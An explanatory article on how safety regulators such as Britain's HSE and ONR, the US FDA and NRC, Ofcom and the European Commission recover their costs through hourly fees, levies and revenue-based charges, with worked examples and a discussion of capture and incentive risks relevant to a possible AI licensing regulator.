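# Cost-recovery fees paid by regulated firms to fund safety regulators

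## What cost-recovery fees are and why safety regulators charge them

A cost-recovery fee is what a regulator charges a firm for the work of overseeing it. In Great Britain, operators of chemical plants, offshore platforms and nuclear sites pay these fees. In the United States, drug companies pay them to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. The usual alternative is an appropriation, money that a legislature grants to an agency, mostly from general taxes. Lawmakers could use fees, appropriations or both to fund a regulator whose permission AI developers would need before taking high-risk steps.

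HSE's *Charging for COMAH Activities* (2010), a guide to charges under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), describes a real case involving a medium-sized petrochemical plant with up to 287 people on site and enough flammable material to harm people beyond its fence. The operator had to write a safety report explaining why the plant was safe enough and send it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE staff spent 511 hours assessing the report, and the environment agency that regulates such sites jointly with HSE spent another 50. A follow-up inspection took 45 hours of HSE's time and 5 of the agency's. The operator pays for all of this time. HSE multiplies its recorded hours by a published hourly rate, which HSE (2026) raised to £218 for these sites from 1 April 2026. At that rate, HSE's assessment of the report would cost the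 operator about £111,000, and the agency would invoice separately for its own hours.

### Why permission takes so many hours

HSE needs those hours because it has to assess the plant before anything goes wrong. HSE's *Permissioning and licensing* defines a permissioning regime as one in which a hazardous activity can start or continue only with the regulator's consent, licence or acceptance of a safety document. HSE reserves these regimes for dangers such as a single event causing several deaths. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly uses hold-points, stages at which a nuclear licensee must stop until ONR gives formal consent.

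A regulator that acts after a breach can visit some firms, answer complaints, investigate accidents and leave everyone else alone. A permissioning regulator has to deal with every firm in the class and test each firm's whole argument for being safe. Scott (2000), in *Charging into COMAH*, described this work from an inspector's view when the COMAH rules arrived. Under the previous rules, an operator could simply describe its plant and safety measures. Now it had to justify why it had chosen those measures and explain how they would work. The assessment team had a manager, an environmental inspector, specialists who usually came from process safety, mechanical engineering and control systems, and at least one person to check the operator's predictions of an accident's effects. The team had up to twelve months to complete the assessment. The work also recurs, because HSE expects operators of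 the most hazardous sites to review their reports at least every five years.

HSE (2012) estimated in an impact assessment that an ordinary workplace inspection ending in a formal enforcement notice would take an average of 1.5 days, or about 11 hours. The petrochemical plant's safety report took about 46 times as long. This comparison is a little unfair because major accidents also take a lot of time. The 2010 guide includes a serious refinery fire that took HSE 1,114 hours to investigate, more than the 996 hours it spent on a refinery's safety report. But few sites have a fire like that, while every site in the top hazard class has a safety report.

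### How a fee differs from a fine, an audit bill and a tax

A fine punishes a breach, but in permissioning regimes HSE generally recovers the cost of all its work whether or not it finds one. The plant's operator would therefore have owed the money for those 511 hours even if the assessors had found nothing wrong. Fee for intervention is an awkward hybrid, under which HSE bills ordinary workplaces for its time only when an inspector finds a material breach of the law. HSE still calculates the sum from hours and a rate, but a firm could understandably call it a fine because it pays only when caught.

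The operator of a chemical plant cannot choose its regulator, negotiate the price or go elsewhere next year, as a company can with a private auditor. It can dispute an invoice, but regulations oblige it to pay, and the regulator decides who does the work. According to HSE's *Competent Authority guidance on cost recovery for COMAH activities* (2025), even when HSE brings in an outside contractor, it manages the quality and hours of the contractor's work and passes on the actual cost.

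Fees are harder to distinguish from taxes. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money*, the UK government's rulebook on public spending, follows the national statisticians, who normally class a charge as a tax if it exceeds the cost of the service or has no clear relation to a service for the payer. A levy, meaning a periodic payment that every firm in a class owes regardless of how much work the regulator did on it that year, therefore usually counts as a tax. The most recent guidance, HM Treasury's *DAO 05/26 Service Level Costing* (2026), draws a similar distinction based on whether the amount a payer owes relates to the level of service it gets. "Service" is an odd word for an inspection that the firm did not ask for and that mainly protects its workers and neighbours, but the firm does get permission to operate.

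### The Treasury's full-cost rule

HM Treasury's default is that any charge of this kind should recover the full cost, so that government neither makes a profit nor leaves taxpayers to cover a loss. Full cost includes overheads, depreciation and the cost of capital as well as salaries, which is part of the reason an inspector's hour costs £218.

Charging more or less than cost needs the Treasury's explicit consent. Ministers who want to charge less should have a plan to reach full cost within a reasonable period. Charging more needs an explicit ministerial decision and specific authority in statute, as does a cross-subsidy, where one group of payers covers part of another group's costs. Parliament normally has to grant the power to charge at all, and regulations cap many of HSE's fees at the costs it reasonably incurred.

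Fees do not always recover as much as the rule suggests. The National Audit Office's *Financial management of fees and charges* (2025) covered seven government services, and only four of them met their cost-recovery target in 2023-24. Those that aimed for full recovery got back 88% of their costs on average, and six services that meant to cover their costs fell a combined £340 million short. Departments took an average of 63 weeks to change a fee. These services came from across government, so the figures provide little evidence about HSE or ONR in particular, but a delay of more than a year would matter a good deal to a regulator whose costs were rising fast.

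The rule also leaves a new regulator without fee income at the start, because it has to recruit and train inspectors before it can invoice firms. It can include depreciation on start-up costs in its later charges, but someone else has to fund those costs in the meantime.

### The case for charging

HSE argues that the people who create a risk should pay for regulating it, and in 2012 it linked this to the "polluter pays" principle from environmental law. The economic argument behind the principle concerns harm that falls on others. HSE put the yearly cost of health and safety failures at £14.0 billion in 2009/10 prices, of which employers bore only £3.1 billion. A cost-recovery fee corrects very little of that, since it charges firms for the regulator's hours and not for the harm. It does give them some reason to do better, though, because a poor safety report takes longer to assess, as Scott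 pointed out, so a careless operator gets a larger bill.

Another argument for these fees is fairness, since others must pay for overseeing a hazardous firm if the firm does not. In New Zealand, a general levy funds most of the safety regulator's services to business. MBIE, the country's business ministry, argued for separate charges on major hazard sites because their extra oversight costs considerably more to deliver.

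Hourly fees also tie a regulator's income to its workload, so income rises as firms build more plants or submit harder cases. Under an appropriation, the work can grow while funding stays the same. By 1992 the FDA was taking, on average, more than three times the 180 days the law allowed for most new drug applications, according to BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, a briefing from the biotechnology industry's trade association. Congress responded with user fees, the American term for payments to an agency by those who use its services.

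Finally, fees reduce what taxpayers pay for regulation. The National Audit Office gives this as a reason for cost recovery, along with clearer information about what a service costs. HSE expected its fee for intervention and a new charge on boreholes to shift about £39 million a year in costs from taxpayers to businesses.

Each pound of fee income can either save taxpayers money or enlarge the regulator's budget, but not both. If a finance ministry cuts a regulator's grant by the amount the fees bring in, taxpayers save money and the regulator has no more inspectors than before. HSE proposed its fee for intervention scheme after the government had told it to save at least 35% over four years, and it warned that without the new income there would be less inspection and enforcement. In that setting, fees make up for lost funding. HM Treasury's *Fees and Charges Template* is the form departments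 complete when they propose a charge, and it includes a question about whether the income will replace existing grant or add to it.

### The case against

The oldest worry about these fees is regulatory capture, in which a regulator's decisions come to favour the firms that fund it. The risk seems to depend heavily on how the fees are designed. A British plant operator who resents an invoice cannot cut off the Health and Safety Executive's funding, because the law requires payment and many other operators pay too. American drug companies are in a stronger position. The FDA negotiates the terms of its fee programme with the industry every five years before Congress renews it, and the fees now cover over 75% of the cost of reviewing human drugs. If the programme lapsed, the FDA would lose its authority to collect them. BIO, a biotechnology trade association, recalls that thousands of drug reviewers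 faced the prospect of layoff notices in past rounds as the expiry date approached. It also insists that the fees change no safety standard. Even if that is right, a regulator in that position might hesitate to antagonise the companies it negotiates with.

Charging by the hour creates the opposite temptation, over-servicing, which means doing more chargeable work than the risk warrants because it brings in income. When the consultants Deloitte & Touche evaluated the first two years of COMAH charging, some regulated firms suspected that inspectors chose chargeable tasks over free ones. Some inspectors said they had targets for chargeable days and felt under pressure. HSE replied that it set no targets for chargeable hours and that nobody had shown that any decision fell outside its enforcement policy. The firms' suspicion was reported in a questionnaire that only 109 of 314 firms returned,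 and their responses are better evidence of distrust than of over-servicing.

Fee for intervention drew sharper criticism because the income from it depends on finding fault. In *Triennial Review Report*, an independent review of HSE for the government, Temple (2014) called tying a regulator's funding to "fines" a "dangerous model". British safety law mostly sets goals and leaves the inspector to judge whether a firm has met them, so a need for income could skew that judgement, or appear to. A separate panel examined the scheme the same year and found no evidence that it had influenced enforcement policy decisions, according to HSM's *Fee for Intervention should stay, says report* (2014).

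The last objection is that fees weigh more heavily on small firms and newcomers. Assessment costs do not shrink in proportion to the business. An agrochemical warehouse in HSE's 2010 guide, with about 25 people on site, needed 142 hours of HSE's time for its safety report. At the 2026 rate that is about £31,000, or £1,240 a head, compared with roughly £620 a head for a refinery with 350 employees. A start-up would also owe the money before it had sold anything. HSE considered exempting very small businesses and start-ups from fee for intervention, but its preferred option going into the public consultation did not exempt them. The full-cost rule also makes relief awkward, because if large firms pay extra so that small ones pay less, the charge becomes a cross-subsidy and will normally count as a tax.

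### The main regimes, and what to ask of them

HSE began charging for COMAH work on 1 April 1999, at £102 an hour. The Health and Safety Commission, which then oversaw HSE, had opposed charging and left the decision to ministers. Many inspectors also disliked the idea and feared it would harm their good relations with the chemical industry. HSE's *Cost recovery for offshore activities* (2024) describes a similar hourly scheme for offshore oil and gas, which covers work such as assessing the safety case, the offshore equivalent of the safety report. The offshore scheme began no later than early 2002, because it was already running when Deloitte & Touche reported on COMAH charging. Fee for intervention followed in October 2012.

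The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) relies more heavily on fees from the firms it regulates than the rest of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) did when ONR was part of it. By 2012, ONR was recovering virtually all its costs from nuclear licensees, while HSE's directorate for other hazardous installations recovered about 60% of its costs.

The American drug fees are older than HSE's COMAH charges. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act became law on 29 October 1992, and the first five-year programme covered fiscal years 1993 to 1997. It included performance goals from the start. These are targets, usually review deadlines, that the agency accepts in connection with its fees.

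All of these schemes can be judged partly by whether the money became regulatory capacity, meaning skilled staff, the tools they need and the time to use them. Income is a poor guide to capacity because a regulator can collect more and still be unable to hire a process safety engineer at public-sector pay, lose the gain to a cut in its grant, or spend part of it on running the charging system. About a quarter of the firms that answered Deloitte & Touche's survey thought the regulators had become less efficient under COMAH charging, and one reason they gave was the paperwork it created. Most inspectors thought their work had become more efficient. Headcounts, vacancies and hours spent on assessment are better evidence than either group's opinion.

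The other question is whether the fees changed the regulator's decisions, including what it approved or refused, which sites it inspected, and when it took action. This is much harder to answer, because there is seldom an identical tax-funded regulator to compare with. Some changes are also what the fees were meant to achieve. A drug review might get shorter because twice as many people are reading the file, which is an improvement, or because a reviewer with a deadline stops asking questions, which puts patients at risk. Outsiders may not be able to tell which has happened for years.

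## Deciding which work to charge for and who pays

A regulator that charges by the hour has to decide which hours to charge for. Taxpayers pay for the hours it leaves out. But if it charges for everything, operators must pay to ask a question or contest a decision, and they may well stop doing either. HSE has decided this separately for chemical sites, offshore platforms and ordinary workplaces, and has reached different answers.

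### Who pays under COMAH

HSE needs a legal power to charge fees. For COMAH, that power comes from section 43 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which lets ministers set fees by regulation. Ministers used it to make regulation 28 of COMAH, which requires a site's operator to pay for the work regulators do under COMAH. HSE bills only the operator. If an investigation takes inspectors to a contractor who had been working on the site, the operator pays for that visit too, but the charges stop if the investigation moves on to matters outside the operator's responsibilities.

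COMAH divides sites into an upper and a lower tier, according to the type and quantity of dangerous substances they hold. The UK business department's *Review of Enforcement in the Chemicals Industry (COMAH)* (BIS, 2013) reported about 950 sites in total. Every operator must have a written policy for preventing major accidents, but only upper-tier operators have to submit a safety report.

The tier also determines whether the operator pays when HSE inspects for everyday dangers, such as an unguarded machine. HSE charges upper-tier operators for this work too, even if it finds nothing wrong, unless the dangerous substances are incidental to the main business. At a lower-tier site, everyday dangers come under Fee for Intervention, so HSE charges only if it finds a material breach.

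Any threshold like this gives firms a reason to stay under it. BIS heard that some businesses deliberately kept their operations too small for COMAH to apply, which limited their growth. The fees are probably a minor part of the reason, because the safety report takes so much work. *"Demonstration" under COMAH* (Patterson and Berentzen, 2001), written by a safety manager at the chemical company Hickson & Welch and an official of the industry's trade association, estimates that the report took up about half the effort of the company's safety, health and environment department in 2000.

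The operator usually gets separate bills from HSE and the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales, each charging its own hourly rate. ONR takes HSE's place on licensed nuclear sites. HSE's invoice shows who did the work, the hours spent on each activity and comments explaining them. In 2002 the Environment Agency was unwilling to provide as much detail routinely. HSE said the extra cost would be substantial compared with the agency's small COMAH income.

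### What operators pay for

The charge for a safety report covers the time assessors spend reading it and any further information they request. It also applies to reports on plants that the operator has yet to build or start up. If the assessors decide they need to see the site, HSE bills the visit as an inspection, which includes preparing for it, writing up the findings and reviewing what the operator did about them.

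In the Deloitte & Touche evaluation, firms questioned how much of the bill was for time away from the site. HSE replied that inspectors had always done this work, but firms had not seen it before. It added that better preparation shortens visits, which makes office time a larger share of the bill. This explanation seems fair, but an operator can do little to check whether 30 hours of preparation should have been 20.

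HSE and the agencies also charge for enforcement and for investigating major accidents, serious near misses and some complaints. The operator therefore pays for regulators to gather evidence against it and decide whether to prosecute, even if no prosecution follows. It also pays for them to assess whether an accident at one site could trigger another at a neighbouring site.

Most of the resulting bills are modest. According to BIS, the regulators recovered an estimated £3.5 million from about 200 companies in chemical manufacturing and warehousing in 2011/12, an average of £17,500 each. Inspections alone cost an average of £7,500 per company across all COMAH sites. When BIS excluded the biggest and most complex sites, including eight refineries, half of the rest had received invoices below £5,000.

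In some years, however, fees were well above the average. A few businesses reported swings of around £100,000, which the regulators said would come from investigating a major incident. The firm would then get the bill while it was also paying to repair the plant. Difficulty budgeting was already a common complaint in the Deloitte & Touche evaluation, and HSE said it could not forecast the hours because they depended on what inspectors found.

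### What stays off the bill

In England and Wales, HSE stops charging for enforcement once it has obtained a summons from a magistrates' court. In Scotland, it stops when the case passes to the procurator fiscal, the public prosecutor. From then on a court is dealing with the case, and the firm does not have to pay hourly fees for the prosecution while defending itself. HSE also undertakes not to claim its earlier investigation costs again as legal costs.

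A similar cut-off applies to appeals. HSE can serve an improvement notice, which orders a firm to put something right, or a prohibition notice, which stops an activity. If the firm appeals, HSE does not charge for its work on the appeal from the day the employment tribunal receives the papers. Otherwise the firm would pay for both sides of the appeal, and HSE could make appealing expensive by preparing at length.

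Operators can also contest a decision that followed an inspection or investigation through the formal Regulatory Challenge Mechanism, and HSE does not charge for its time at any of the three stages. This matters most for technical disagreements, because an engineer who thinks an inspector has misunderstood a pressure relief system should be able to say so without first getting approval to spend money.

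Billing disputes are free for a simpler reason: if HSE charged for handling them, it would earn money from its own mistakes.

Two other exclusions seem more administrative. Regulators do not charge the operator for work that another charging scheme already covers, or for examining the external emergency plan, which the local authority writes. In its charging proposals, *Control of Major Accidents and Hazards (COMAH)*, the Environment Agency planned to bill local authorities for its help in testing those plans. HSE notes that the authorities may recover such costs under another COMAH regulation.

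The last exclusion is for advice. HSE does not charge a company for advice before COMAH applies to it, so a firm planning a warehouse can ask for free whether its stock would bring it under COMAH. General advice on ordinary health and safety law is also free. But HSE charges for work connected with a safety report even before it receives the report, and it expects operators to read the published guidance before they ask an inspector. People on both sides made mistakes about which work was chargeable.

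### Whether charging made operators talk less

The Deloitte & Touche evaluation gave some indication of whether inspectors were right to fear for their relations with the chemical industry. The consultants wrote four reports on the effects of charging under COMAH, its administration, the handling of queries and disputes, and the hourly rates. For the COMAH report, they surveyed operators that had received at least two invoices, and about a third replied. They also consulted trade organisations, unions and the regulators, according to a law firm's summary, CMS Law-Now's *Environment law update* (2002).

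The evaluation found that operators and inspectors were both unsure whether advice was chargeable. HSE responded that COMAH advice was free and that operators had the wrong impression. It added that operators might also not be asking for advice because a question could lead an inspector to take regulatory action, which HSE would charge for.

This explanation is more troubling than the one it was meant to replace, because a clearer guide can correct a mistaken belief about the price of advice but can do much less about an operator who understands the rules, suspects that a valve is undersized, and sees that a free conversation about it may lead to a chargeable investigation. Such an operator would have some reason to keep quiet even under a tax-funded regulator, since enforcement is unwelcome whether or not it is charged for, but the fee gives it another.

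Patterson and Berentzen, who represented firms that had to pay, described inspectors looking at their watches and announcing that the next part of the visit was chargeable. They may have exaggerated, but they also gave a specific example of charging discouraging contact between inspectors and industry. In one region, HSE inspectors stopped attending the regular meetings of a chemical industry safety group because they could not charge for the time. HSE later reversed that decision, but Patterson and Berentzen thought the distrust remained.

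There was some evidence in the other direction. Both sides prepared better for visits once there was a charge for them, discussions were more focused, and operators saw inspectors as more professional. A focused meeting is probably a better use of a specialist's time, but it may also give the plant manager less chance to mention something odd that is not on the agenda.

The evaluation could not show how much charging had changed what operators told inspectors. Charging began on the same day as COMAH, which required tougher safety reports. Patterson and Berentzen blamed the worsening relationship partly on confusion over those reports and partly on wider planning restrictions around chemical sites. Every COMAH operator was subject to charging, so there was also no uncharged group for comparison.

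CMS Law-Now reported that the consultants had concluded that charging had not harmed health and safety performance in these industries. This is weak reassurance, because regulators told BIS in 2013 that COMAH sites typically had about five accidents a year serious enough to report to the EU, and two years of figures that small would reveal only a very large change. The law firm's summary also needs some care. It described HSE's hourly rates as significantly lower than others, whereas HSE recorded ministers as saying that the consultants' work suggested the rates were high.

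Charging probably did make some operators more guarded in the early years, but nobody measured how many or what they held back. It does not seem to have permanently ruined their relationship with regulators. In 2013 BIS heard that relations between the chemical industry and its regulators were generally good and that firms valued the inspectors, although the same firms called charging "a major irritant".

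HSE responded to the evaluation by rewriting its charging guide and internal manuals to make clearer what was chargeable. Ministers decided that the scheme needed no fundamental change and were satisfied with the procedure for disputed invoices. An operator could take a dispute through three levels, the last of which was a panel that included an outside expert in the industry. In the ten months to the end of January 2002, HSE received 191 queries, equal to 7% of the invoices it had issued, and most were only requests for clarification. Scott had explained that inspectors took no part in invoicing or debt collection, so they did not have to chase payment from a company whose safety report they were assessing.

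### Charging offshore

Offshore safety cases were introduced after the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea, which killed 167 people. According to HSE's *Charging activities*, the government decided in autumn 1998 to introduce charges for the offshore, rail and gas transportation industries as well as for COMAH. The offshore charging rules took effect on 7 October 1999, and Process Engineering's *HSE set to charge oil and offshore industry for safety work* (2000) reported HSE's assurance that inspectors' methods would not change.

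Offshore, the firm that prepared the safety case pays, usually the installation's owner or operator. HSE starts charging for assessment when it receives the case and stops when it has told the firm its findings. If it asks further questions that do not delay the decision, it charges for that work as inspection. This makes little difference to the total because HSE charges the same hourly rate for both.

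Contractors do much of the work on a platform, and HSE has had to decide who pays when it inspects them. It charges the platform's operator for checking how the operator manages the risks that a contractor creates, but charges nobody for auditing the contractor's whole business. HSE also cannot charge for inspecting a mobile drilling rig while it is out of use for repairs, because the rig does not legally count as an offshore installation during that time. Charging resumes once the rig is ready to leave for work in UK waters.

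Less advice is free offshore than under COMAH. General guidance that takes only a brief telephone call is free, but HSE charges firms to discuss a particular safety case before they submit it, for example to find out whether a design feature is likely to be acceptable. HSE encourages these discussions because it has little time to resolve problems once the formal assessment begins. Charging for them is therefore slightly strange, although a specialist may spend days on them and they mainly benefit one company.

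HSE also charges for preparing and serving enforcement notices offshore, even when a tribunal finds on appeal that the firm should not have received the notice. Only HSE's work on the appeal is free. This policy seems to protect nothing except HSE's income.

Platform operators receive separate bills for environmental regulation from OPRED, the Offshore Petroleum Regulator for Environment and Decommissioning, which is part of the government's energy department. OPRED and HSE work together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR). HSE's *Cost Recovery by the OMAR Partnership* explains that the partnership is not a legal entity, so each member has to recover its costs under its own legislation.

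OPRED and HSE charge for different things. According to OPRED's *Cost Recovery for Offshore Petroleum Functions* (2026), a company may have to pay even for advice on whether it needs to apply for a permit, but OPRED stops charging when formal enforcement begins, so it serves notices at its own expense. OPRED also bills for inspectors' travelling time on each visit, whereas HSE's COMAH rate spreads the cost of travel across all operators. The operator of a distant platform therefore pays OPRED more than the operator of one close to shore. This matches the cost of each visit more closely, but is unrelated to how dangerous the platform is.

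OPRED sends each company a breakdown of its hours before the invoice so the company can query them. Disputes go to a deputy director and then to OPRED's director. Unlike HSE's panel, this process involves no outside member.

### Charging only firms that break the law

Fee for Intervention applies where HSE's other charging schemes do not, which includes most ordinary factories, building sites and warehouses. A firm pays only if the inspector finds a material breach, meaning one the inspector considers serious enough to require a written notice, so it owes nothing for trivial faults. The fee covers the time HSE spends identifying the breach, helping the firm correct it, investigating and taking enforcement action. HSE estimates that an ordinary inspection ending in a formal notice takes 11 hours. Forbes Solicitors' *HSE confirms increase to cost recovery rates across key regulatory regimes*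 (2026) reports a rate of £188 an hour for this scheme, so the firm would owe about £2,070.

An inspector generates income by writing to a firm about a missing handrail, but not by mentioning it in conversation. Temple's triennial review warned about "fines" against this background. The UK government responded by promising measures to review the scheme.

HSE's chair, Judith Hackitt, defended the principle, saying it was right for firms that failed in their legal duties to pay HSE's costs (Vallely, 2014, *Fee for Intervention is effective and should stay, says report*). She was responding to a panel that had found no evidence that the fees influenced enforcement policy. According to HSMsearch, a professor of public policy chaired the panel, and its other members came from a trade union, the Federation of Small Businesses and the government department responsible for HSE. The finding carries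 some weight because small firms, which had good reason to complain, were represented. But the panel looked at the first 18 months, and a slight tendency to put marginal faults in writing would be very difficult to detect from outside.

The disputes process caused problems for longer. At first, disputes went to a panel with a majority of HSE staff and one outside member. OCS Group, a facilities management company, sought judicial review, arguing that HSE was judging its own case. In September 2017 HSE handed disputes to an independent panel chaired by a lawyer. Independence matters more for Fee for Intervention than for COMAH charges, because a firm disputing a Fee for Intervention invoice is often also disputing whether it broke the law.

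Fee for Intervention has not been a reliable source of money. British Safety Council's *HSE increases Fee For Intervention (FFI) charges by almost 20 per cent* reports that HSE lost £1.9 million on the scheme in the previous year. HSE raised the hourly rate from £129 to £154 in April 2019 and blamed inflation and several years of deficits. The losses count against the idea that HSE was using the scheme to make a profit, but the worry about incentives remains, because managers with a deficit to close have more reason to want chargeable breaches than managers who are covering their costs.

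A bigger limitation for a permissioning regulator is that these fees bring in nothing when an inspection finds no material breach. In its 2023 *Consultation on proposed changes to Cost Recovery*, HSE proposed to recover the full cost of regulating pipelines, onshore oil, gas and geothermal sites, and wind and marine energy. It argued that these industries needed inspection before anything went wrong and that it had to recruit and keep highly specialised staff to do it. Where no other charging scheme applied, HSE could recover costs only through Fee for Intervention, which it said did not support that kind of proactive regulation. At the time, HSE could charge the full cost of regulating an offshore pipeline within 500 metres of an installation, but farther along the same pipe it could charge the operator only if it found a material breach.

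## Setting the amount by hourly rate, levy or turnover

A regulator can set an hourly rate for the work it charges for, or it can divide its costs among all the firms it oversees, charging each a fixed sum or an amount based on its size. HSE charges by the hour. The US nuclear regulator charges by the hour for some work and bills firms annually for the rest, while Ofcom and the European Commission charge large online companies according to their revenue or number of users.

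### Building an hourly rate

HSE uses the same method for all its hourly rates, although the environment agencies it works with have their own. It adds up the gross salaries of the staff, the overheads of the particular regime and a share of what the whole organisation spends on things like IT and offices. Regime overheads include managers, scientific advice, operational support and travel to sites. The rate is then:

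hourly rate = (salaries + regime overheads + share of corporate costs) ÷ chargeable hours

Suppose a regulator has 50 inspectors who cost £80,000 each a year, so salaries come to £4 million. Regime overheads add £2.4 million and a share of corporate costs adds £1.6 million, bringing the total to £8 million. Each inspector records 800 chargeable hours a year, or 40,000 between them. Dividing £8 million by 40,000 gives an hourly rate of £200, of which only £100 covers salaries.

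Eight hundred hours is less than a full working year because it excludes the time inspectors spend on leave, training and writing guidance. It also excludes any work that HSE cannot attribute to a specific site and function, which HSE counts as an overhead. Firms still pay for this time through a higher rate for the hours on their invoices.

Suppose the 50 inspectors record only 32,000 chargeable hours the next year because firms have postponed new plants. The regulator still has to pay salaries and rent, so it has to raise the rate to £250. A 300-hour assessment that used to cost £60,000 now costs £75,000 for the same work. If the regulator keeps the old rate, it collects £6.4 million and is £1.6 million short. Losing staff also raises the rate, though by less. If ten inspectors resign and the other 40 record 800 hours each, salaries fall to £3.2 million but overheads stay the same, and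 the rate becomes £225.

From 1 April 2026, HSE charges £218 an hour for COMAH work and £332 for offshore work. The COMAH rate was £202 in 2024, according to HSE's *Cost recovery for COMAH Activities*, and £212 in 2025. The table applies the 2026 rates to two pieces of work, using illustrative hours.

| Regime and year | Hourly rate | Assessing a safety report or safety case (300 hours) | Inspection (40 hours) |
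|---|---|---|---|
| COMAH, 2024 | £202 | £60,600 | £8,080 |
| COMAH, 2025 | £212 | £63,600 | £8,480 |
| COMAH, 2026 | £218 | £65,400 | £8,720 |
| Offshore, 2026 | £332 | £99,600 | £13,280 |

The COMAH rate rose by about 8% in two years. HSE needed a minister's approval for the 2026 increases, and it did not apply them to interventions already under way on 1 April.

HSE charges about 50% more per hour for offshore work than for work at a chemical plant. Offshore work may cost more, perhaps because it needs more senior specialists or more expensive travel, or HSE may have fewer chargeable offshore hours over which to spread its costs. An operator who sees only the rate cannot tell which explanation is right, and the second could mean that the regulator is badly organised.

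### The American nuclear regulator's mixture

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses American reactors and many other users of nuclear material. By law it has to recover roughly its whole budget from fees, apart from a list of excluded activities. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) starts with the $971.5 million budget Congress approved for the year. The NRC subtracts $152.6 million for the excluded activities, leaving about $819 million. It expects $188.2 million of this to come from service fees for work on particular firms, such as licensing and inspections. The remaining $630.6 million has to come from annual fees, a levy on everyone who holds a given type of licence.

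Taxpayers cover the costs that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) excludes from its fees. These include $14.4 million for general homeland security work, $13.7 million for fee-exempt nonprofit educational institutions, and $10.4 million that the NRC does not recover from small firms. Congress set some of the exclusions, and the NRC chose the others. A regulator that must recover its full costs can use a list like this to avoid charging licensees for work that has little to do with them.

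The annual fee for each of the 95 operating power reactors is $5.554 million, up from $5.319 million in 2025, with another $325,000 charged for spent fuel storage and decommissioning. The fee rose partly because of building work for the NRC's office move and partly because the NRC expected $15.5 million less in service fees from this group. Service fees were expected to fall in part because the NRC had become faster at reviewing licence renewals and had finished assessing a small reactor design by NuScale. Annual fees make up whatever service fees do not bring in, so less hourly work on some projects raised the annual fee for every reactor.

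Each payer's fee also depends on how many payers share the total. The Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status and became the 95th reactor in the group. If the other 94 had covered the same total without it, each would have owed about $59,000 more.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) raised its standard hourly rate from $318 to $337, even though the costs that go into the rate fell by 3.3%, to $788.9 million. The rate rose because the staff hours over which the NRC spreads those costs fell by more, 8.7%, from 2.57 million to 2.34 million. The NRC had lost the equivalent of about 121 full-time staff from direct programme work, mostly through a federal resignation scheme and other voluntary departures, and it expected slightly fewer productive hours from each person who remained. More than half of the $337 pays for overheads.

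Unlike the invented regulator, the NRC divides its costs by all the hours that staff spend directly on its programmes, including the many hours it does not bill to any particular firm. If applications dwindle and the same staff move to general research, the hourly rate stays the same and the annual fees rise.

Developers of advanced reactors pay a lower rate of $154 an hour for certain activities. Congress created this rate in the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law meant to speed up the deployment of new nuclear technology, and it took effect on 1 October 2025. It covers the salaries and benefits of reactor safety staff but not overheads. For a 300-hour review, for example, a developer would pay $46,200 where another applicant would pay $101,100. Taxpayers cover the overheads, at a cost of $19.4 million in 2026. This is a fairly good way to help newcomers, because other licensees do not pay for the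 discount and anybody can see how much it costs. Developers also still have some reason to submit a decent application, because they pay for each extra hour.

For many licences to use nuclear materials, the NRC charges a flat fee that applicants know in advance. It calculates the fee by multiplying its hourly rate by the average time such applications took over five years. The 2026 rule also introduced fixed caps on service fees for requested work that ends in a final safety evaluation. President Trump had ordered the caps in 2025 as a way of enforcing deadlines. Applicants will "know in advance the maximum fees they could face", according to an NRC announcement quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news*.

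If fees for a review are capped, other licensees could end up paying for the hours above the cap, because the NRC recovers through annual fees any costs that service fees don't cover, unless those costs are excluded from fee recovery. A cap also removes any financial reason for the NRC to prolong a review. Whether it would discourage the NRC from asking a necessary but time-consuming question depends on how high the cap is.

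### Charging online companies by size

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act, which requires online services to protect their users from illegal content and children from harmful content. It would be hard to run this regime on hourly bills, because much of the work concerns a whole industry and there are a great many services. Ofcom instead charges large companies a percentage of their revenue. Ofcom's *Online safety fees* (2025) gives the formula:

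percentage = Ofcom's online safety costs ÷ combined qualifying worldwide revenue of all liable companies

Qualifying worldwide revenue is what a company earns worldwide from the parts of its regulated services where people may encounter other users' content, search results or pornography. A company pays if this reaches £250 million a year, unless its UK revenue from those parts is below £10 million. Kendall (2025) explained to Ofcom in *Implementation of the Online Safety Act* that the technology secretary had accepted its recommended threshold with small services in mind.

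For the first charging year, 2026/27, Ofcom used revenue from 2024 and issued invoices in October 2026. Before setting the final percentage, it suggested that companies plan for about 0.02% to 0.03%, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom closes initial online safety fees notification window*. At those rates, a company with £1 billion of qualifying revenue would owe £200,000 to £300,000. A company at the threshold would owe £50,000 to £75,000, and one just below it would owe nothing.

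When Ofcom charges by turnover, it does not have to justify its hours to the companies that pay, but it does have to establish how much each one earned and from what. If a company sells advertising across a shop, a discussion forum and a news site, and only the forum counts, the company has to apportion the revenue on a "just and reasonable basis". Just over 40 companies notified Ofcom in the first year, and some left out the evidence or explanations it had recommended, so Ofcom used its legal powers to demand more. If one company understates its revenue, the percentage goes up for the rest.

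The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a similar purpose but uses a different formula. The European Commission directly supervises platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and charges their providers an annual supervisory fee. It first divides its estimated costs for the coming year by the number of services it has designated, allowing for any added partway through the year, then adjusts this basic amount in proportion to each service's users. A provider's total fee cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide annual net income in the preceding year, as the European Commission (2023) explained when it drafted the rules. Net income is profit, so this fee is less closely tied to turnover than Ofcom's.

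Suppose supervision costs €48 million and there are 24 services, so the basic amount is €2 million. A service with twice the average number of users would owe about €4 million. But if its provider made €5 billion in profit, the cap would reduce the fee to €2.5 million. A provider that made a loss would owe nothing, however many users it had. This may become important for AI companies, which can attract enormous numbers of users long before they make a profit. According to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026. That designation brings it within the fee regime.

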